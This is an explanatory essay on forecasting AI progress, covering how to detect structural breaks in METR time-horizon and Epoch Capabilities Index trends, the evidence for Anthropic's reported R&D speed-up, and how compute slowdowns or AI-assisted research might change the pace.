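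The same paper argues that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of three hours. An agent would complete 46% of the one-hour tasks and 32% of the two-hour ones. Its risk of failure appears to fall over time, because 70% of the attempts that survive the first hour also survive the second. But the risk is constant within each task, and it only appears to fall because most of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks. Repeated runs at the same task can help separate the two explanations. In METR's data, a model usually passes every run at a task or fails every run, which suggests that differences between tasks matter a lot.

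Even a correct account of how agents fail wouldn't explain why horizons keep doubling. One proposal is that training data drives the trend. On this view, a task is a series of subtasks, and an agent can't yet do some share of the subtasks in its field. An agent completes half of all tasks with 34 subtasks if that share is 2%, and half of those with 69 if it is 1%, so halving the share doubles the horizon. If the share falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and developers multiply their data by the same factor each year, the horizon grows exponentially.

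This proposal would let a forecaster calculate the effect of a slowdown in data growth. If data had been growing fourfold a year while horizons doubled every seven months, a drop to 1.5-fold growth a year would lengthen the horizons' doubling time to two years. The proposal would also mean that training a model extensively on coding does little to improve its performance in fields with few training examples.

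The proposal is still a conjecture. Developers now produce much of their data through reinforcement learning, which makes the relevant amount hard to measure. Models can also complete longer tasks by reasoning for longer, without any new data. Because data, compute and spending have grown together, a close fit between data and horizons wouldn't show that data was the cause.

### Which knowledge improves a forecast?

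An explanation fitted to past results can make a forecast worse. The explanation GPT-3's developers gave for its poor scores on Word in Context would have had this effect. Ge and colleagues' two-part model of base ability and reasoning has a related weakness, because its turning points come from the same horizons it is meant to explain.

Information about inputs is more useful, because forecasters can measure inputs separately from the trend. Moore's law predicts a technology's cost from the date, while Wright's law uses cumulative production. The two laws give the same forecast if production grows at a steady rate, but if production slows, only Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly. A forecaster who links AI capability to training compute can likewise revise a forecast when companies cancel data centres, well before a weaker model appears.

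A forecaster who doesn't know why a trend holds can still benefit from knowing what might limit it. Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula to estimate how much text a far larger model would need, although nobody had established why the formula held. Comparing that estimate with the amount of text available shows roughly when developers will have to depart from the conditions the formula was fitted to. Limits on chips, electricity and money can give similar warnings. But developers may find a substitute, as aircraft designers did when they replaced propellers with jets, so the forecaster also has to estimate the chance that they will.

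## How can a forecaster tell that a trend has changed pace?

A trend has probably changed pace if a bent line fits its past data much better than a straight one and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend's level or slope a structural break. Analysts have claimed three recent ones in AI: faster growth in METR's time horizons from 2024, faster growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from April 2024, and a near-doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, since October 2025. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is fairly good. The evidence for the Anthropic speed-up is weaker, because a one-off jump could account for part of it and the company withheld most of the supporting evidence.

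### Jumps and bends

A trend line with one break needs two extra constants. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, t the date and s the date of the break:

before s: y = a + b × t

after s: y = a + b × t + c + d × (t − s)

The constant c is a one-time jump in level, and d is a change in slope, whose effect grows every month.

Mistaking a one-time jump for a change in slope distorts distant forecasts the most. Suppose horizons double every 200 days, so that a threshold five doublings away is 1,000 days off and one ten doublings away is 2,000 days off. A jump of one doubling brings both dates forward by 200 days. If the slope doubles instead, the waits fall to 500 and 1,000 days.

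A one-time jump is easy to mistake for a faster trend when the record is short. If models appear at a steady rate over T years and a jump of one doubling happens halfway through, a straight line fitted to the whole period will be too steep by about 1.5 ÷ T doublings a year. A trend of two doublings a year would look like 3.5 if fitted over one year and 2.4 if fitted over four. Forecasters can usually tell the difference once they have more data from after the jump, but they don't have that data yet when they are studying the past twelve months.

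### Testing a date chosen in advance

The economist Gregory Chow described the standard test for a known date in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960). The forecaster fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and adds up the squared errors in each case. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is large for the amount of data:

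F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 2k)]

S₁ is the squared error with one line, and S₂ is the squared error with two. There are n data points, and each line has k constants, here two.

Suppose splitting the record halves the squared error, from 6 to 3. With 12 models, F is 4.0. This is below 4.46, the threshold that F would exceed by chance 5% of the time if the trend were steady, so the forecaster can't rule out a steady trend. With 24 models and the same halving, F is 10 and the threshold is only 3.49, so the forecaster can reject a steady trend at the 5% level.

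If only one constant, such as the slope, may change, the forecaster divides the estimated change by its standard error and squares the result. In a long record with no break, this value exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

These thresholds hold only if the forecaster had a reason to pick the date before looking at the scores, such as the release of the first reasoning model. They don't hold for a date picked because the chart appears to bend there.

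### Searching for the date

A forecaster who tests every possible break date and keeps the one with the largest test statistic is more likely to get a large value by chance. Donald Andrews calculated how much higher the threshold must be to allow for this in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (1993). When testing for a change in one parameter and searching only the middle 70% of the record, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to 8.85, or 8.68 in the corrected table he published ten years later. The estimated change must then be nearly three standard errors from zero instead of two. By a standard approximation, a forecaster who searches for the date but keeps the threshold of 3.84 will find a break in roughly a third of steady trends.

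A trend may also break more than once. In *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998), Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron search for the set of break dates that gives the smallest total squared error. They then test one break against none, two against one, and so on, with a higher threshold at each step. Their method also gives a confidence interval for each date. It needs enough data between breaks to fit a line, so a dozen models are rarely enough to identify more than one break.

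Andrews's table assumes a long record of quantities that don't trend, so it is only a rough guide for AI. A forecaster can instead simulate several thousand records with one steady slope, using the real release dates and realistic noise, and search each for a bend in the same way as in the real data. If a fifth of them show a bend as sharp as the real one, the real bend is weak evidence of a change in pace. The simulated noise should persist from one model to the next, because Farmer and Lafond found that unusually fast years tend to cluster, and clusters look like breaks. The simulation should also repeat any other choices the forecaster made after seeing the data, such as which benchmarks or companies to include.

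### Faster time horizons from 2024

Kwa and colleagues suggested in 2025, based on only six models, that horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024. Later models supported this. METR added models released through November 2025 and reports a doubling time of 109 days since 2024 on the original tasks. The added models weren't available in early 2025, so this is better evidence than any test on the first six points.

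The change of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 then made the speed-up look larger. The table converts METR's doubling times to doublings per year, which are easier to compare.

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 1.9 a year | 1.9 a year |
| Since 2023 | 2.2 a year | 2.8 a year |
| Since 2024 | 3.4 a year | 4.1 a year |

Growth since 2024 exceeds the long-run rate by 1.5 doublings a year on the original tasks and by 2.3 on the new ones. So about two thirds of the apparent speed-up was already present before METR changed the test. The remaining third came with the new tasks, though fitting a somewhat different set of models also had a small effect. Costa's estimate of how much the new tasks stretch the scale would shorten the doubling time on the original tasks from 109 days to 90, almost exactly the 89 that METR found on the new ones.

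Some of the extra steepness on the new suite comes from its two oldest models, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. From the first version to the second, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the original tasks, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the new ones. With less growth in 2023, the trend appears to turn more sharply afterward.

METR switched its testing software at the same time. To isolate the effect, it reran five models on the old tasks and found that GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The other models' horizons moved less, and the direction varied, so METR attributes only a small share of the change to the software.

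The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days with the original tasks, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days. With the new tasks, the interval is 107 to 161 days, so the long-run figure falls outside it. METR points out that the new estimate of 131 days is inside the old interval, but adds that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give and the two suites share most of their tasks.

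Part of the 2024 change may also have been a one-time jump. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the leading models' time horizons passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises. A model improving at a constant rate would have crossed this range quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% horizon has a different shape, stagnating after GPT-4, rising steeply until OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and then returning to its earlier slope at a higher level. Another commenter placed Claude Opus 4.6 on the same straight line as o3 and GPT-5.2. If the commenters are right, reinforcement learning gave models a large one-time gain in reliability, and a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate from the period of fast growth.

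The 50% horizon hasn't shown a matching slowdown. The frontier was at 320 minutes in November 2025, and at the long-run rate it would have reached about nine and a half hours by early May 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at that point was 16 hours or more.

### What the window does to a date

A forecaster who believes in the 2024 break should fit only the data since then, and one who doesn't should use the whole record. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January update, and the one-month threshold is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes:

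log₂(10,020 ÷ 320) = 4.97 doublings

| Data used | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | late July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | early September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | early February 2027 |

Every row uses the same starting point, threshold and assumption of exponential growth, yet the dates span nearly 18 months. Statistical uncertainty within a window matters less than the choice of window. Across METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, the forecast ranges from 532 to 800 days, a spread of about nine months. Uncertainty about the starting point has a similar effect. The middle row becomes 769 days if the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 170 minutes, the bottom of its interval, and 495 days if it was 729 minutes, the top.

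The window since 2023 mixes a slow year with two fast ones if growth sped up in early 2024, and it leaves out four years of useful data if growth never changed. A forecaster who is unsure whether growth sped up should publish the earliest and latest forecast dates with a probability for each, rather than a single date between them that follows from neither belief.

By November 2026, after one more year of growth, the three rows imply very different horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours. But none of the tasks METR was using in January took people more than about 30 hours, so forecasters couldn't have used that suite to tell the two faster rates apart.

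### The bend in the ECI

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a break in its own index. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release, placing the join where the lines fit the data best. With data to December 2025, the join fell in April 2024. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, so the pace increased by roughly 90%.

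The ECI is a useful check on METR's trend because it doesn't use human task times, so an uneven time scale between 2 and 30 minutes can't have caused the bend in the ECI. The check is only partly independent, though, because both trends are based on many of the same models. Any break caused by developers concentrating on easily graded work would appear in both.

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause, although OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's date. Fitting two lines that have to meet can produce such a gap, because the fit can't show a sudden jump and shows an earlier change in slope instead. Suppose the frontier jumped 3 points in September and then grew by 15 points a year instead of 8. Extended backwards, the new line gets closer to the old one by 7 points a year, so the two meet about five months before the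 jump, in April. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, a starting date that fits the arrival of reasoning models better.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company. The 2024 speed-up came largely from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled. OpenAI overtook the other companies, and for a while its trend was nearly identical to the industry's. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change in 2024 but doubled in late 2025.

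Comparisons between companies need care, though, because an index that gives each model one number hides what the model is good at. Ho and colleagues say their method can detect rapid accelerations, but they also found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. If a company trains heavily for coding while testers add more coding benchmarks, its trend line will steepen even without broader improvement.

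### Anthropic since October 2025

The most consequential claim that a trend has changed pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. After eleven weeks working with Anthropic's internal data, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

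Most of the public evidence is a single chart of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the chart includes unreleased models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

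Chance alone is unlikely to explain the apparent change. The estimated ratio is more than twice as far from 1, which would mean no change, as it is from the bottom of its interval. If the errors are roughly normal, that puts the estimate over four standard errors above 1, which would pass even Andrews's stricter threshold for a date found by searching. But this calculation assumes that the points are independent and that the trend changed slope without a jump in level.

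Neither assumption is safe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models. dprkay infers that they are probably versions of those public models saved at a different stage of training. Their scores differ from the public models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If dprkay is right, the two models add little independent evidence about the slope.

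Other choices in the analysis matter more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the report, Rodriguez says that nearly all of them were around two. When METR included every developer's models in the fit, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

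The size of a speed-up also depends on the old pace. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. dprkay puts the new slope at 29 points a year, which implies an old slope of about 15. If an old slope of 18 would have been more typical, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of about 1.6 times rather than 1.9.

### A jump at Mythos

According to Rodriguez, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in capability. After allowing for that jump, Ord found that the trend's slope had risen by a factor of only about 1.4.

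A forecaster who looks only at public models can explain the whole change as a jump at Mythos, with much the same slope before and after. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi calls this a valid reading of the public record, though he was always sceptical of it. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out, because they continue to climb steeply after the jump. dprkay found that the data fit well with both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised that ratio to 1.69.

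METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But compute could still explain the jump, as dprkay points out. Anthropic's compute could have grown at its usual long-run rate while the company trained some Opus models with less compute than the trend implied, then caught up all at once with Mythos.

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). From the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, thezvi notes. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it included newer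 unreleased models.

These estimates are closer than the headlines suggest, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's 1.7. The interval also leaves open whether the pace has doubled. The exact figure matters because Anthropic had set two years of progress in one year as a threshold for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

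### Was AI assistance the cause?

A test for breaks can show when a trend changed pace, but not why. METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the company is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

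The published support for the 80% is mostly circumstantial. The speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code unsupervised for hours, and in around 15 interviews, staff described AI as a great help. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, if AI speeds up half the work on a project twelvefold and leaves the other half alone, the project finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

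METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR kept the right to say where its findings depended on redacted material. It says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the argument.

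Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR took no payment, disclosed the redactions, and published conclusions less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own August report. But it depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, which critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) see as a limit on its independence. An outside check gives some further support to the finding, though more to the size of the speed-up than to its cause. Rodriguez says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

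nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. OpenAI's slope doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been responsible, and the usual explanation is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's slope doubled once as well, a year or so later. It may simply be the same speed-up reaching a second company. Rodriguez's summary of METR contains a partial reply, that a breakthrough, new data or a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, however, so persistence alone doesn't point to AI assistance.

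Epoch AI's public trend has stayed close to its 2024 pace, which is compatible with either account. The frontier includes only the best public model, so a company that is behind can speed up without changing it. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, and a rival ten points behind goes from 12 points a year to 24. The rival needs about 13 months to catch up, and until then the frontier keeps rising at 15 points a year. The frontier also leaves out any progress in unreleased models.

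The two explanations differ on what should happen at other companies. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up again, as it did in 2024, when its own agents take over more research. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, OpenAI has already had its speed-up and should continue at its current pace.

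## How should a forecast allow for breaks still to come?

Nobody can predict when most breaks will happen, but a forecaster can choose a method that recovers quickly after a break and widen the forecast's range to allow for future ones. Economists have worked for decades on methods that recover quickly, because inflation and output often change pace without warning.

### How far back to look

A shorter fitting window adapts faster to a new pace and is less likely to average over two different paces, but it gives a noisier estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that forecasts can be more accurate when the window includes some data from before the last break than when it starts at the break.

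Farmer and Lafond's model, in which the estimated slope is the average of the yearly changes in the window, helps to explain this. Suppose the window contains v years since the break and w years before it. The slope changed by δ at the break, and the yearly noise has a standard deviation of K:

expected squared error of the slope = K² ÷ (v + w) + (δ × w ÷ (v + w))²

The first term is the effect of noise, which shrinks as the window gets longer. The second is the bias from the older years. The table assumes that the break happened two years ago and that K is one doubling.

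| Years in the window | Error from noise | Total error if growth rose by 1 doubling a year | Total error if growth rose by 2 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (since the break only) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.18 |

Adding one older year improves the estimate after the smaller change, but any older data make it worse after the larger one. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the size and date of the break from the same few points, and may get both wrong.

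Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also considered fitting the same model over several windows and averaging the forecasts, which reduced the squared error in many of their simulated cases with breaks. The growth rates from METR's three windows, which start in 2019, 2023 and 2024, average 2.9 doublings a year. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at that rate puts one-month tasks in early August 2027. Models released since 2024 count in all three windows and those from before 2023 in only one, so averaging favours recent data without requiring the forecaster to decide whether a break occurred. The average gives a reasonable single guess but hides how much the windows disagree, with dates from February 2027 to July 2028.

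### Correcting a forecast by its latest error

Another remedy is to measure how far the newest observation lies from the fitted line and add that gap to every later forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction. Michael Clements and David Hendry's *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996) studies it as a defence against breaks.

Extending METR's long-run trend from GPT-5 gave a horizon of about seven hours for February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting the forecast for this gap of 0.78 doublings would bring every later date forward by about five months. That is the right adjustment if the gap came from a lasting jump in ability. But the model's horizon on METR's private tasks alone was 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the trend predicted. If that figure is closer to the truth, the corrected dates would all be about five months too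 early.

Averaging the last few errors makes the correction less sensitive to one bad measurement but slower to respond to a break. The correction can't fix a wrong slope. If the fitted line rises by two doublings a year and the real trend by three, the corrected forecast for a year ahead will still be one doubling too low.

### How often do technologies jump?

These methods help only after a break has happened. To judge how likely future breaks are, a forecaster can start with the history of other technologies. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is the best-known attempt to count past breaks.

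AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

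Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 had a large, robust one. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. One was the first nuclear weapons, a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years.

AI Impacts looked for technologies likely to have jumped, so it treats its counts as a loose upper bound. A LessWrong post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. Its guess is that closer study would confirm about a third of those as large and robust. That would be four in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends. The post suggests that even 8% may be too high.

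For AI forecasts, the definition matters more than the selection. At seven months per doubling, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of 150,000. Even a moderate discontinuity would therefore require going directly from a model with a one-hour horizon to one with a horizon of about 75 working years. A jump of two doublings would make many AI forecasts badly wrong, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it. The study found no jump of ten years or more in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, won a major competition in 2012, but those results rule out only enormous jumps.

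AI Impacts also noted several lasting changes of slope, which are more relevant here. The doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 after the invention of the printing press. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, and then by 129 a year. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts was rising by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987 increased the rate to 5.7. But AI Impacts did not set out to count such changes, so its study gives no rate for them.

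### A simple allowance

A forecaster can estimate a rate from the trend's own past. Suppose someone accepts that AI progress has changed pace twice in seven years, in 2024 and, more doubtfully, in late 2025. If changes arrive at random at a constant rate, that rate is 2/7 a year, and the expected number in the next three years is 6/7:

chance of no change in three years = exp(−6/7) ≈ 42%

So if a forecast extends the current slope for three years, the pace is more likely than not to change within that time.

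The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two changes. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about one change every 29 years to one a year, so the chance of three years without a change could be anywhere from 5% to 90%. The central estimate of that chance rises from 42% to 65% if the forecaster doesn't count the second change. A constant rate is also doubtful, because some causes of breaks, such as a shortage of chips, become more likely as spending grows.

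Even a rough allowance for future breaks shows how much wider the forecast should be. Suppose a threshold is nine doublings away and the current pace is three doublings a year, so a straight extrapolation reaches it in three years. Now suppose the pace changes once, at a random time within those three years, and is equally likely to halve or double.

| What happens in the next three years | Probability | Time to the threshold |
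|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles | 29% | 1.5 to 3 years |
| No change | 42% | 3 years |
| The pace halves | 29% | 3 to 6 years |

The middle 80% of these outcomes runs from 2.0 to 5.0 years. With one past change instead of two, it runs from 2.4 to 4.3 years. Neither interval includes measurement noise, so both add to the uncertainty that METR and others already publish. The late side is longer because halving the pace adds more time than doubling it removes.

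The weakest assumption is that a slowdown is as likely as a speed-up. Both supposed past changes were speed-ups, so a forecaster using only statistics might expect another. Forecasters who study the causes of progress expect some forces to speed it up and others to slow it down.

### If compute growth slows

Compute has grown exponentially along with METR's time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to the horizons if compute growth slowed. Their model has two equations:

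horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods get more out of each unit of compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. In the second equation, researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and further improvements may get harder to find.

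If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a proportional rate. A compute slowdown therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Because horizons and compute have both grown steadily since 2019, Whitfill and colleagues derive the rule that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if one halves, the other does too.

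Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the developers varied the compute but largely kept the same algorithms. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. Ten times the training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two model families and the trend flattened somewhat at the high end of compute.

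The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI is then predicted to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More distant thresholds are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace. For example, if growth falls from two doublings a year to one after two years, a threshold six doublings away is reached one year late, and one ten doublings away is reached three years late.

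The model assumes that experimental compute, rather than the labour of human or AI researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This assumption rules out a rapid acceleration driven by AI doing research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%.

Newer figures support the expectation of a slowdown, though not its exact date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the company is using all of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies started with 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates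 continued, they would have about 80% within five years.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Data Insights* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% of it in about three years instead of five. Their own growth would then have to fall towards 2.5-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a drop from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 198, almost exactly METR's long-run figure.

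A slowdown of this kind wouldn't stop progress. Epoch AI points out that companies could keep adding chips without increasing their annual spending, and that the chips would improve. But fourfold growth would continue only if spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

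### Ord's argument about reasoning models

Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. He argues that reinforcement learning has improved models mainly by letting them use much longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning costs more money every time the model is used.

He also argues that reinforcement learning itself scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more reasoning compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the slope for training is roughly half as steep, matching the gain from reasoning would take about 10,000 times more training compute. Such increases were affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training bill, but they become very expensive once it costs as much as pretraining.

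In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Rapid progress during 2026 is therefore no evidence against his prediction. He also warned that METR's benchmark takes little account of cost, so its horizons might keep rising because developers spend more on each task.

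Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, and although each token was more expensive, the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when AI first completes it might cost $500 two years later.

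Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak evidence. OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Falling costs undercut the claim that reasoning models will stay expensive to use. They do less to undercut the claim that the best models will improve more slowly, because they show how quickly others catch up with a level already reached. But cheaper reasoning does let a developer buy more of it with the same budget, which would postpone the slowdown Ord expects. To test Ord's prediction, a forecaster should track the cost of each result as well as the time horizon.

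### If AI speeds up research

AI could also raise the pace by helping to develop its successors, as METR believes has already happened at Anthropic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies add no more staff or compute. Their condition is:

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

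They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This implies a return to research of 1, meaning that 1% more research effort brings 1% more efficiency in the long run. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by another 1%, or about 15% per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

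Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when AI gave engineers almost no benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. At that rate, the feedback would be too weak to sustain an acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

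That conclusion could easily change. If all the benefit had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. If engineers had overestimated and the true gain was twofold, spreading it evenly would give only 4%. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with the same growth in research effort, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

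Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually produces another of about 0.6%, then one of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. Stronger feedback would raise that total and steepen the trend long before progress could sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI development can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without crossing it. The trend line alone therefore does not reliably show whether such a break has begun.

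The acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. On a chart, a growth spurt would at first look like the start of a steeper trend but turn out to be a one-time jump. They also think an acceleration is more likely at first in easily checked tasks such as coding, so progress on benchmarks could speed up more than progress in AI's other abilities.

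Both this forecast and Whitfill and colleagues' depend on whether research can progress without more compute. The feedback may more than offset a compute slowdown if AI researchers can replace experiments with better ideas, but cheap AI labour will add little if every new idea needs a large experiment. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive, so a forecaster should give some probability to each case.

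### Pauses and conditional forecasts

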